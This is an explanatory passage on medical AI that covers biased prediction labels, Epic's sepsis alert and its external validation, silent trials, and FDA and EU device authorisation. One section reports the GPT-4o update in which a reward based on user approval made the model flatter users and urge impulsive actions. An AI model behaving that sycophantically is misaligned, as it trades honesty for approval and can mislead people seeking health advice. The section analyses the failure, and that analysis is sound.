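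MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019) identified the algorithm as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported that New York's financial and health departments were opening an investigation. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the departments called on Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. The FDA had no obvious role, because the 2016 law that excludes some clinical decision support from device rules also excludes software that analyses past claims to predict future use of care.

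*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) supports the diagnosis. It again compared models that differed only in their label, and the health label substantially reduced the gap between racial groups. The cost model also overestimated women's illnesses by 0.73 conditions more than men's, an error that a check for racial bias alone would have missed. The health-label model showed no such gap between women and men.

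### When past treatment hides the danger

Even a perfectly recorded label can mislead. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk predicted death, which hospitals rarely record incorrectly. But the records showed which patients died after the care they received, and the hospital needed to know which patients would die if it sent them home.

Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma, because they go straight to intensive care. If they were sent home, 20% would die. A model that predicts a 5% risk for asthma patients would be accurate in tests on more patients from the same hospitals, but a hospital that used the prediction to send them home would quadruple their death rate. The same label, whether the patient died, would be fine for forecasting deaths under the hospital's usual care. Developers therefore can't judge a label without knowing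 how the model will be used.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, the 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues that made the discovery famous, traces it to a mid-1990s project that compared several kinds of model. One kind produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. The most accurate models were neural networks, whose workings nobody could read. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The team still rejected them for use on patients because, although it knew how to correct the asthma problem, it couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women, like asthma patients, received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective.

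For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 patients from that project and tested it on another 4,352. The model shows the effects of most inputs in separate graphs, which experts can redraw or delete. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The model performed slightly better than the less readable methods they tried, with an AUC of 0.857.

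This kind of review works only if someone notices that a pattern is wrong. The asthma rule contradicted what doctors know, but reviewers would probably miss a misleading pattern that fits doctors' expectations. Simply retraining the model without the asthma input isn't safe either, because the model can learn the same pattern from related inputs such as wheezing.

### Rewarding what users like

Chatbots can acquire a bad target through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, "reward signals" score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. These signals define the target, as labels do for a predictive model. Developers want to reward answers that are good for the user, but they have to use signals they can measure.

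OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong in an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The updated model became noticeably sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

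OpenAI believes that the update's changes, taken together, weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small invented example shows how that could happen. Someone asks whether to stop taking blood pressure tablets because they feel fine. A careful answer advises against it and scores 0.8 for quality but 0.5 for user approval. A flattering answer praises the user for listening to their body and scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on approval, the total reward is:

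(1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

With *w* at 0.2, the careful answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66, but with *w* at 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The answers and their scores on each signal are the same in both cases, so testing the signals separately would reveal nothing wrong.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial shared a weakness with the new reward signal. Similarly, checking the cost algorithm against costs had been reassuring because costs were what it was built to predict. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

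The release began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode was short, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

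OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. Its account of the cause is plausible but incomplete. The company called it an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included updates to how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI didn't say in this account whether anyone was hurt.

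### Auditing a target

Developers can check for a bad target before training a system, and a hospital can do much the same before buying one. For example, suppose the developers of the invented sepsis alert propose the label "a doctor prescribed antibiotics".

They should begin by naming the true aim, which is easiest to find by asking what decision the system informs. The alert sends a nurse to examine a patient, so its aim is to find patients whom earlier treatment for sepsis would help. Compared with that aim, "a doctor prescribed antibiotics" already looks like a doubtful thing to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend making this comparison for every algorithm an organisation uses, and their playbook includes these examples.

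| System | True aim | What it measures or predicts | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Illness that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will probably use | Equally ill patients use different amounts of care, depending on race and insurance |
| Missed-appointment prediction | Patients who choose not to come | Any missed appointment | People who couldn't get there count as unwilling |
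| Prediction of new disease | Start of the disease | A diagnosis code on a bill | The code depends on the doctor and on billing habits |
| Grading of knee X-rays | Severity of arthritis | Severity as a radiologist sees it | Radiologists miss some causes of pain in underserved groups |

Next, the developers list the people whom the data measure badly. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats some measurement bias as inevitable and gives underdiagnosis as a medical example. For the sepsis alert, the list might include older patients who don't develop a fever and patients who can't describe their symptoms in the language spoken on the ward. Nurses may know more about these patients than developers can learn from the dataset.

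The developers can then train the same model on several labels and see which patients move up or down the ranking. For sepsis, they might try antibiotics, blood tests that show failing organs, and doctors' judgements on a sample of records. If the ranking hardly changes, the choice of label matters less. At one hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, then looked for those conditions in the records. The existing triage system caught these conditions much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients.

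The most revealing test compares groups' true outcomes at the same score. Suppose the alert gives a 20% risk to 1,000 patients who speak the ward's language and to 1,000 who don't, and doctors prescribe antibiotics to 200 in each group. The model looks perfectly calibrated. But reviewers find sepsis in 210 of the patients who speak the language and 290 of those who don't, so patients who don't speak it have to be sicker to get the same score. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, call a proxy biased if even the best possible model of it that uses each patient's group leaves a gap like this between groups. They also warn that trying to make a model fairer on a biased proxy, such as by fitting a separate model for each group, can make it less fair on the true outcome.

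The measure of need used in this test has to be independent of the label, or the test will repeat the original mistake. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before release, requires a measure that a clinician could defend, that isn't derived from the label or the data behind it, and that comes from outside the model's training data pipeline. If the verdict depends on which measure the auditors choose, the framework requires them to obtain an independent one but doesn't automatically stop the release. It also limits the gap between a group's average score and its average need to 10 percentage points. This limit suits common conditions better than rare ones. If 3% of patients have sepsis, a model could miss a group's entire risk and still stay within the limit.

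It also matters whose interest the target serves. Predicting cost was a reasonable choice for organisations that pay for care, since the program was partly meant to save money. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a demonstration by Isaac Kohane, a Harvard professor of biomedical informatics. GPT-4 recommended growth hormone for a short boy with low hormone levels when told to act as a children's hormone specialist, but gave a scientific-sounding case for refusing him the treatment when told to act as an insurer's representative. This was a single case, and only the instructions changed. But Kohane argues that human feedback during training also determines whose perspective a model favours, and patients have no way to see that influence.

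When an audit finds a bad target, retraining on a better label is usually the best remedy. If the maker won't do that, or the data don't exist, a hospital can collect new data or stop using the system. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose making the developer and a named clinical leader jointly responsible for this check, and holding back the system until they have revised the target.

### Outcomes that nobody records

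Every alternative label also has gaps. A chronic illness is recorded only if the patient sees a doctor, so a count of illnesses probably still understates the needs of people who can't get care. Blood tests have the same weakness. Obermeyer and colleagues describe an organisation looking for patients with poorly controlled diabetes. If it had trained a model on all its patients, everyone without a blood sugar test would have counted as healthy. Instead, it trained the model only on patients who had taken the test, applied it to those who hadn't, and planned to send home testing kits to those at highest predicted risk. The kits matter because untested people may differ from tested ones in ways the model can't detect.

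An audit that finds no gap is also weaker evidence than one that finds a gap. Mhasawade and colleagues show that if a measure results from the true outcome and has no bias of its own, a gap in the measure implies a gap in the true outcome. But without further assumptions, finding no gap in the measure doesn't rule out a gap in the true outcome, because a noisy measure can hide a real difference.

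Hospitals didn't send asthma patients with pneumonia home, so there are no records of how those patients would have fared there, and sending them home to improve a dataset would be unethical. In such cases, developers have to rely on medical knowledge or restrict the system to decisions that the records can inform. With chatbots, the outcome does happen, but the company usually doesn't find out about it. It can count the thumbs-up for an answer about blood pressure tablets without learning whether the user stopped taking them.

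## Testing on patients and sites absent from the training data

A model with a sound label can still fail on patients unlike those it learned from. Developers usually test a new model by setting aside a random share of their records, perhaps a fifth, and training on the rest. This test can reveal whether the model has just memorised its training records. But both sets of patients come from the same hospitals, scanners and years, so a good result is weak evidence of how the model will perform elsewhere.

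### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* stand for a patient's inputs and *y* for the outcome, such as whether the patient develops sepsis. Pr(*x*, *y*) is how often each combination occurs in a population, and it can be split in two ways:

Pr(*x*, *y*) = Pr(*x*) × Pr(*y* | *x*) = Pr(*y*) × Pr(*x* | *y*)

The term Pr(*y* | *x*) is the chance of the outcome among patients with those inputs, which is what the model tries to learn.

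In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, Pr(*x*), differs between the training data and the place of use, but Pr(*y* | *x*) doesn't. A sepsis alert might move from a hospital with mostly middle-aged patients to one with many patients over 85. Even if the same readings carry the same risk in both places, the model's training data included few such patients, so it estimates their risk poorly.

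In *prevalence shift*, Pr(*y*) changes but Pr(*x* | *y*) doesn't. The disease becomes more or less common, but ill and healthy patients each look the same as before. This can happen when a model built in a specialist clinic is used in general practice.

In *concept shift*, Pr(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same inputs indicate something different. The blood oxygen reading of 95% that GPT-4o flagged in Nairobi is an example, because the normal range changes with altitude. A change in prevalence also alters Pr(*y* | *x*), but developers can calculate by how much. Concept shift covers the changes that prevalence can't explain.

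For a test with sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, used where a share *π* of patients are ill, the positive predictive value (PPV) is:

PPV = *sπ* / [*sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*)]

This is why the figure in the earlier screening example fell from 47% to 14% when the share of ill patients dropped from 10% to 2%. Predicted risks also need correcting. If a model trained at 10% prevalence puts a patient at 30% risk, the same patient's risk at 2% prevalence is about 7%. Developers can make that correction without retraining if only prevalence has changed. That is rarely true, because patients who reach a specialist usually have more advanced disease than those in general practice.

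### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

A model takes a *shortcut* when it relies on something that accompanies the disease in the training data but has no medical connection to it. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues demonstrated this with chest X-rays from two American institutions. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify the institution from the image alone with more than 99.9% accuracy. One clue was the small metal marker that technicians place on patients to show left and right.

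A pneumonia model trained on X-rays from two institutions reached an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those institutions but only about 0.82 at a third. Ranking patients solely by where their X-ray came from, without looking for pneumonia, gave an AUC of 0.86. The hospitals had such different rates of disease that combining their data, which usually seems like a safeguard, created this shortcut.

Scanners cause the same problem within a single hospital. Staff take portable machines to patients who are too ill to stand, so a model can learn to associate portable images with illness. It will look accurate until it is used at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

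### Fairness corrections that fail elsewhere

Models can also use a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on one collection of chest X-rays and compared how often they missed illness in different groups. The gap between age groups reached 30%. Gaps tended to be larger when patients' demographic details were easier to recover from a model's internal representation of the image.

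Some of the models used training methods meant to close such gaps. One method penalises the network for keeping information that reveals a patient's group, and another gives more weight to the group with the worst results. These methods worked on new X-rays from the same collection, with little loss of AUC, but some of the fairer models were less evenly calibrated between groups.

The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other collections. The models with the best overall accuracy (AUC) on the original collection also tended to have the best AUC on the others, but fairness did not carry over reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnostic task and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer on the original collection tended to be less fair on the others. One model, trained on a different collection, had wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate. At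 a new site, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

So a developer who picks the model with the smallest gap in its own data may pick badly. Yang and colleagues got better results on average by choosing, among the accurate models, the one that retained the least demographic information. This rule is useful when no outside data exist, but it isn't guaranteed to work, and it would be wrong for diseases in which a demographic characteristic matters medically, as sex does in breast cancer.

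### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American maker of health record software, sells a sepsis alert that hundreds of hospitals have used. Epic built the first version with data from three healthcare organisations and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, the tool did not need FDA review before hospitals used it.

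In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. *External validation* means testing a model on patients from outside the organisations that supplied its training data. The team used records of 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, during which the model calculated a score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%).

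The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, but they were just one in 38 of the patients flagged.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure comes from how Epic labelled sepsis cases. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, co-author Karandeep Singh explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when.

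*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they stopped at the point where the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, no better than chance, when they stopped at the first sign that staff suspected it, such as an order for a blood culture. Scores from early in a stay are based on fewer test results, which may explain part of the drop. But the model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly detecting treatment that had already begun, a shortcut like the metal marker on the X-rays.

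Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and had left out the tuning that hospitals need to do. Epic also said the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

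The argument about the threshold is weak because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A committee at Michigan's hospital had also chosen 6 for its real alerts, which is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. The argument about tuning is better. Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the study lacked the "required validation, analysis, and tuning" that organisations need to do before deployment. But if every hospital has to do that, Epic's published AUC was never a reliable guide to the AUC any one hospital would get.

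Epic also pointed to a more favourable study, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. In that study, researchers at MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system, and Case Western Reserve University found that sepsis warnings helped staff. Both studies could be right, because the model's performance varied so much between hospitals. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) list AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 at nine other hospitals. Their pooled estimate was 0.65. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

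### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in August 2022 with a different definition of sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* describes the new definition as matching the international consensus. Hospitals can retrain this version on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations were using it, but more than 100 still used the original.

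*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it scored.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
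|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The table also shows that prevalence alone predicts performance poorly. If MetroHealth had differed from Michigan only in how common sepsis was, its positive predictive value would have been about 7%. It was 20%, because the model recognised patients without sepsis much better at MetroHealth. More of MetroHealth's cases began in the emergency department, and the researchers think sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when it develops in hospital.

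The choice of what to count matters almost as much as the choice of hospital. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran the new version, without retraining, at three hospitals near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). They first used a common method that gives each stay one score. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. The AUC with this method was 0.86.

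The researchers then checked, for every hour of each stay, whether a high score in the past two hours was followed by sepsis within the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24. This second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, since nobody on the ward knows in advance which eight hours matter. Many hospitals also mute the alert for eight hours after it sounds, so an early false alarm can silence a correct one that should follow. When the researchers simulated this muting as well, the AUC dropped to 0.53.

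Wong and colleagues also scored predictions one by one and got better results, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours. The difference may be due to retraining, the hospitals, or the exact method. Neither study compared retrained and original versions on the same patients.

### Testing on other hospitals and later years

Developers can start with the records they already have. They set aside whole hospitals rather than random patients, train the model on the rest and test it on the hospitals they left out, repeating this until they have tested it on every hospital. They should report the result for each hospital, because an average score of 0.65 could hide a score of 0.54 at one of them. They should also hold back the most recent year or two of records to test how well the model performs when treatment and equipment change.

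Testing at new hospitals can't expose a bad label if every hospital uses the same one. The hospitals that supply research data also tend to be large and well equipped, so a model can pass at all of them and still fail at a small rural one.

Developers next check the results for each group of patients. The difficulty is usually too few cases. With *n* ill patients in a group, the 95% margin of error for a sensitivity of *s* is roughly:

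±1.96 × √[*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*]

To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points, developers need about 246 ill patients in each group. If 3% of patients have sepsis, that means about 8,200 admissions per group. In the Boston study, the alert caught only 35% of the 54 cases in patients under 34. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 48%.

Recent sepsis evaluations suggest that age deserves more attention than it gets. Tuttle and colleagues found similar performance across racial groups, but the same threshold wrongly flagged under 1% of patients under 34 and 32% of those over 69. Developers can only check performance for groups that someone recorded. If a hospital doesn't note which patients need an interpreter, it can't find out whether the alert fails them.

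### Setting the threshold locally

The sepsis table shows why a hospital shouldn't simply copy another's threshold. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases, and Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer. A hospital can work out how many alerts its staff can answer in a day, find the threshold that catches the most cases within that limit, and check that threshold on more recent patients.

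A new threshold changes the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it can't improve a poor ranking of patients. It may also suit the average patient but not some groups, as the false alarms among older patients in Boston show.

### Running silently

A hospital's stored records may differ from the live data the model will receive, so a silent trial tests the model on that live data. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials, specifies that the model should be frozen. If developers keep adjusting it, the results don't describe any single version.

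*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from an ultrasound image whether a baby's swollen kidney has a blockage that will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUC was 0.90. The team then ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020. The AUC fell to 0.50, and the model was flagging every kidney.

The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEG files, which lose some detail when compressed, and the new ones were PNG files, which don't. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. If the hospital had started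 using the model in August, its results could have steered every family towards surgery.

In the second trial, the researchers reported 100% sensitivity for girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, and took the results for each group as support for the model's safety. But the trial included only six blocked kidneys in girls, and detecting all six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

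A silent trial is also the last chance to collect outcomes that the model hasn't influenced. Once staff see alerts, they order more tests and antibiotics for the patients the model flags, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

Because nobody sees the output, a silent trial can't show whether staff will follow it or whether patients will benefit. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends separate comparative studies to test both. A silent trial can also miss practical problems. In Kenya, the clinic chain Penda Health built a silent mode into an AI tool for its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that slow computer systems were delaying the tool's feedback, which was discovered only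 by watching clinicians at work after launch.

Many silent trials are also less thorough than the name suggests. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, found 75 of them. Most reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what clinicians found in the patients at the time. No formal guidelines existed for running such trials.

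### When the system should give no answer

The maker also has to decide when the system should *abstain*, meaning that it tells staff it can't give a score. Common reasons are a missing input, a patient outside the intended use, or an image unlike any in the training data. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends testing with difficult cases, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before staff see any output.

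Epic's second version has a rule of this kind. The company advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, because early scores vary too much. The rule is sensible, but the headline figures leave out the cases it excludes, which at Michigan were 30% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or only 42% of the total. Makers should therefore report how often a system abstains, and for whom, alongside its accuracy.

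Abstention also depends on the system detecting that something is wrong. A missing blood count is easy to detect, but an oxygen reading of 95% looks the same in Nairobi as at sea level, so a check for unusual inputs would not flag it.

### The case for local validation

*There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model* (Ben Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) argues that no set of tests can cover every place where someone might use a model, because patients, equipment and treatment differ between hospitals and change over time. If this is right, makers cannot meet a requirement to prove that a model works everywhere, and a few good external results may give hospitals false confidence.

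The sepsis studies support that premise, but external tests are still worth doing. Testing at many sites shows how much performance varies and sometimes why, and a local test then shows where one hospital falls within that range. Patel and colleagues and Wong and colleagues both call for local validation before use. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), who formed an international collaboration around silent trials, call the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety a major gap.

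The harder objection is that a hospital may have too few cases, or too little expertise, to test a tool well. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year, 3% of them with sepsis, sees 60 cases a year. With that many cases, it can measure a sensitivity of 80% only to within about 10 percentage points, and it may not employ anyone who can do the analysis. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them.

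Small hospitals can still catch the worst failures by testing on a few dozen patients. Examples include a model that flags every kidney, a laboratory that reports in different units, and alerts that arrive ten times as often as promised. To find subtler problems, hospitals can pool results. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study each ran the same analysis on their own patients, then combined the results without sharing patient data. But pooling works best when the hospitals use the same version of the model, and each hospital that retrains it creates a version nobody else has tested.

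## Authorising a device and its planned changes

After testing a device on unfamiliar patients, the maker submits the results to the FDA or, in the EU, to a notified body, with an application to market the device. Reviewers examine one version of the software, but the maker will probably want to improve it later. The FDA therefore lets makers include a plan for future changes in the same application.

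### Three routes to the American market

Most makers use *510(k)*, a route named after a section of American device law. The maker picks a *predicate*, a similar device already legally on the market, and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology can differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the maker's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

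A maker with no suitable predicate can use the *De Novo* route if the device's risk is low or moderate. The FDA judges the device on its own evidence. If the agency grants the request, it creates a new category of device, and later makers can use the device as a predicate. High-risk devices need *premarket approval*, and the maker has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, normally with clinical studies.

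*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts the entries on the FDA's public list of AI devices up to June 2026.

| Route | What the maker has to show | AI authorisations |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Equivalence to a device already on the market | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | Safety and effectiveness of a new type of low- or moderate-risk device | 40 (2.5%) |
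| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness of a high-risk device | 21 (1.3%) |

Strictly, the FDA "clears" 510(k) devices and "approves" only those that go through premarket approval, so the phrase "FDA-approved AI" is usually wrong.

Of the 40 De Novo grants, 22 created categories in which the FDA later cleared another 181 devices. Sepsis ImmunoScore received a De Novo grant in 2024, so the maker of the invented sepsis alert could try to use it as a predicate. But ImmunoScore is for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis, while the alert scores every eligible adult on the ward. If the FDA decided that this was a different intended use, the maker would need its own De Novo grant, however similar the two programs were.

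### What equivalence proves

A 510(k) clearance means that the FDA found a device comparable to its predicate. It doesn't establish that either device helps patients. Small differences can also add up over successive clearances. If the FDA accepted any device whose sensitivity was no more than 2 percentage points below its predicate's, then after five generations a device could miss 10 more cases in every 100 than the first one did. Special controls can prevent this by setting a fixed minimum sensitivity.

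The first device in such a chain may not have used AI. Alshahrani cites work by Muehlematter and colleagues, who traced the predicates of many AI devices back to products without AI.

The amount of clinical testing behind a clearance also varies. According to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, makers reported a formal clinical trial for 8.6% of the devices and an analysis of past patients' data for 68.6%. For the other 22.8%, they reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to the predicate.

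Relying on equivalence can be reasonable. If a maker adds a clearer display to an established bone-measuring tool, a new trial would probably reveal little. Equivalence is a weaker argument when the benefit depends on how people respond to the device. Two sepsis alerts could have identical sensitivity and specificity, but patients may fare quite differently if one alert goes to the nurse's phone and the other to a screen at the end of the corridor.

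### Review by notified bodies

In the EU, the maker of a device in class IIa or above hires a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. Most devices need no authorisation from a central agency. The notified body's auditors inspect the maker's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. They also review the technical file, which includes a *clinical evaluation*, the maker's evidence that the device is safe, performs as claimed and benefits patients. If both pass, the maker can put the CE mark on the device and sell it across the EU. The auditors return at least once a year.

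Reviewers examine the file of every class III device, but only a sample of the files for class IIa devices and most class IIb devices. A company with many similar products could therefore sell one whose file no outside reviewer has examined. The disagreement over whether Rule 11 puts the sepsis alert in class IIb or III thus affects whether a reviewer is sure to examine its file.

The clinical evaluation covers the device's own benefits and risks. In principle, this is a stricter requirement than showing equivalence, although makers can sometimes use clinical data from an equivalent device. But *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* identifies a lack of standard performance measures and of specific guidance on testing AI models with independent outside data. Two notified bodies could therefore accept quite different tests for similar alerts. Hospitals can't easily find out which tests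 a maker ran, because EU law requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for class III and implantable devices.

The AI Act will require makers to manage risks throughout a system's life. But *Navigating uncharted waters*, a paper on AI in radiology, warns that the Act gives so little direction that some makers may follow the ISO 14971 standard while others use an internal checklist.

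### What the FDA's draft guidance asks for

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance for makers on what to put in a submission and how to manage an AI device from design to use. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page document with recommendations on data, bias, user interfaces and monitoring after sale. The main requests would apply to the sepsis alert as follows.

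| Part of the submission | What the FDA wants to know | For the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where the records came from, who assigned the labels, and how the maker kept test data separate from training data | Which hospitals and years, and how reviewers decided who had sepsis |
| Subgroups | How well the device works for different groups of patients | Sensitivity in patients over 80, with its margin of error |
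| User interface | What users see, when they see it and whether they understand it | Whether nurses mistake "no score" for a low score |
| Monitoring | If the maker relies on monitoring to control a risk, how it will detect and correct a fall in performance | A monthly comparison of alerts with confirmed cases, and the result that triggers an investigation |

The FDA also asks makers to be careful with the word "validation". AI developers often use it to mean tuning a model, while the agency uses it to mean confirming that a finished device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. Reporting good "validation" results from tuning data could therefore make a device look better tested than it is.

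The guidance is still a draft. The FDA's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), states that the draft is "not final nor is it for implementation at this time". Public comments closed in April 2025. The FDA put the final version on its second-priority list for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version has moved to the top-priority list for the following fiscal year, but the FDA had not published it by early December 2026.

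The final guidance may have a different title. In November the agency began using "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its official documents, according to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as 'super intelligence' going forward*. Even once final, the guidance won't bind makers, who can propose another way to meet the law.

Reviewers can already ask for much of this evidence. According to MedTech Dive (2026), Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said in April 2026 that makers must train AI on data that reflect its intended patients and should validate it in those patients. Past submissions often contained less. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that makers reported the demographics of the patients they tested for 31 of 691 devices (4.5%). They gave a sample size for only 323 devices, and the median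 was 300.

### The review of 1,357 devices

Few makers have tested whether their devices improve patients' lives. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They followed links from the FDA's device summaries to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials, and searched the medical literature for each device's name with words such as "mortality".

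| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated mainly on a patient-centred outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes include death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to live independently. Of the 34 trials, 28 instead had a main outcome such as diagnostic accuracy, and three measured effects on work, such as how quickly staff finished a task. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and nine trials reported results for at least one subgroup of patients. The paper describes all 34 as prospective, but its table lists four as retrospective.

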